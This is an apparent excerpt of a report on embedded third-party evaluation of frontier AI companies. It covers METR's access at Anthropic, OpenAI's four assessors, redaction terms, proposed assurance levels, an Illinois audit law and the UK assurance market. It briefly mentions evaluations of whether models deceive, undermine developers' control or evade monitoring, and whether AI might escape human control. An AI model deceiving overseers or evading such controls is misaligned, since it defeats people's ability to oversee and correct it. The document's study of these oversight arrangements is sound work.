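In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six people from METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions that govern them and speak directly to employees. They can also verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments, so the arrangement covers both the models and the organisation's conduct.

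Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto publication, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they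 have to trust METR's judgement of it. In the exercise with four companies earlier that year, METR said that no redactions mattered to its conclusions beyond those noted in the report.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors with separate tasks.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
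| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | One report under Transluce's editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with a test of its monitoring planned | Independent, though OpenAI may redact confidential information or ask for a delay |
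| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Most of this work concerns models and the safeguards around them. Transluce comes closest to auditing the organisation, because it examines the quality of the company's tests, but it can also run some of its own.

Under the terms, Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, even though Apollo Research considers internal use a possible source of the most severe risks. Transluce will give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

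Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which don't let OpenAI demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor also has to keep clients' information confidential, and a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which requests for evidence the client refused.

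In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but considers Altman's promise unmet. The critics are right about the access, since Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

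Even with better access, assessors need an agreed standard for what counts as a good result. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" frontier companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. The companies also don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. METR's staff can therefore give an expert opinion on Anthropic, but they have no agreed requirement to certify it against. For hiring software, by contrast, assessors have had a formula for the impact ratio for decades, but they seldom have the access, data or legal authority to apply it to a vendor's latest version.

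### Assurance levels and compulsory audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine its systems, processes and risks as a whole. An auditor at the highest level could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

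Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. It recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 2, auditors have more access to private information and rely less on the company's statements. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

The proposed audit focuses on the organisation but includes tests of its models. Auditors could define their own metrics instead of confirming results on the company's chosen metrics, which would address the problem of a company setting a threshold as lenient as 0.5. The auditor and the company could publish a summary or a redacted report, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full text.

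An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, makes the state the first in America to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will examine the developer's conduct, not any one model. They will not cover the CV-screening company either, although they may cover the supplier of its language model. Their value to outsiders will depend on who selects the auditors and how much of each report a developer can withhold. Gujarat is a good reason for the state to watch auditor selection closely.

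### The market for AI assurance

In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the British government estimated that 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance products or services, a market worth about £1 billion, but that only 84 of them specialised in it. The others included consultancies and AI developers that sell assurance alongside other work, so the total overstates how many independent testers an employer could hire.

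According to the government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), buyers find it hard to judge the quality of an assessor's work. Assessors struggle to recruit people who combine technical knowledge of AI with an understanding of law, ethics and standards, and the companies they assess may not give them enough information. As remedies, the government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting the firms that provide assurance. It preferred to begin with the professionals because the standards needed for the other two options were still immature. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

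A register of qualified professionals would help employers avoid incompetent testers. It wouldn't change who pays the testers, although a code of ethics might make it easier for testers to refuse a client's request.

Accreditation is furthest along for management systems. A certifier can obtain accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 audits from a body such as ANAB, and ISO/IEC 42006 specifies the competence expected for those audits. An accreditation framework also exists for tests of AI systems, but many of the test methods are missing. A laboratory's accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covers the tests listed in its scope, and the laboratory must validate any method it develops itself. It could in principle seek accreditation for measuring impact ratios in CV-screening software, but it would first have to work out much of the method, including how to choose the CVs and handle missing group labels.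 Product certifiers need published requirements to certify against, and the European ones for AI systems are still drafts.

With new funding, the number of assessors may grow faster than standards bodies can agree on methods. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the spread of the technology it will evaluate. Anthropic points out that there is no settled system for funding this work and no standard for how evaluators should report their findings.

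For now, an employer that wants the CV-screening model tested may have to hire a laboratory accredited for something else, such as software security testing. Its engineers may have no experience judging which applicants are qualified, in which case the employer would need to bring in recruiters to label the CVs, preferably people who don't work for the company selling the model.
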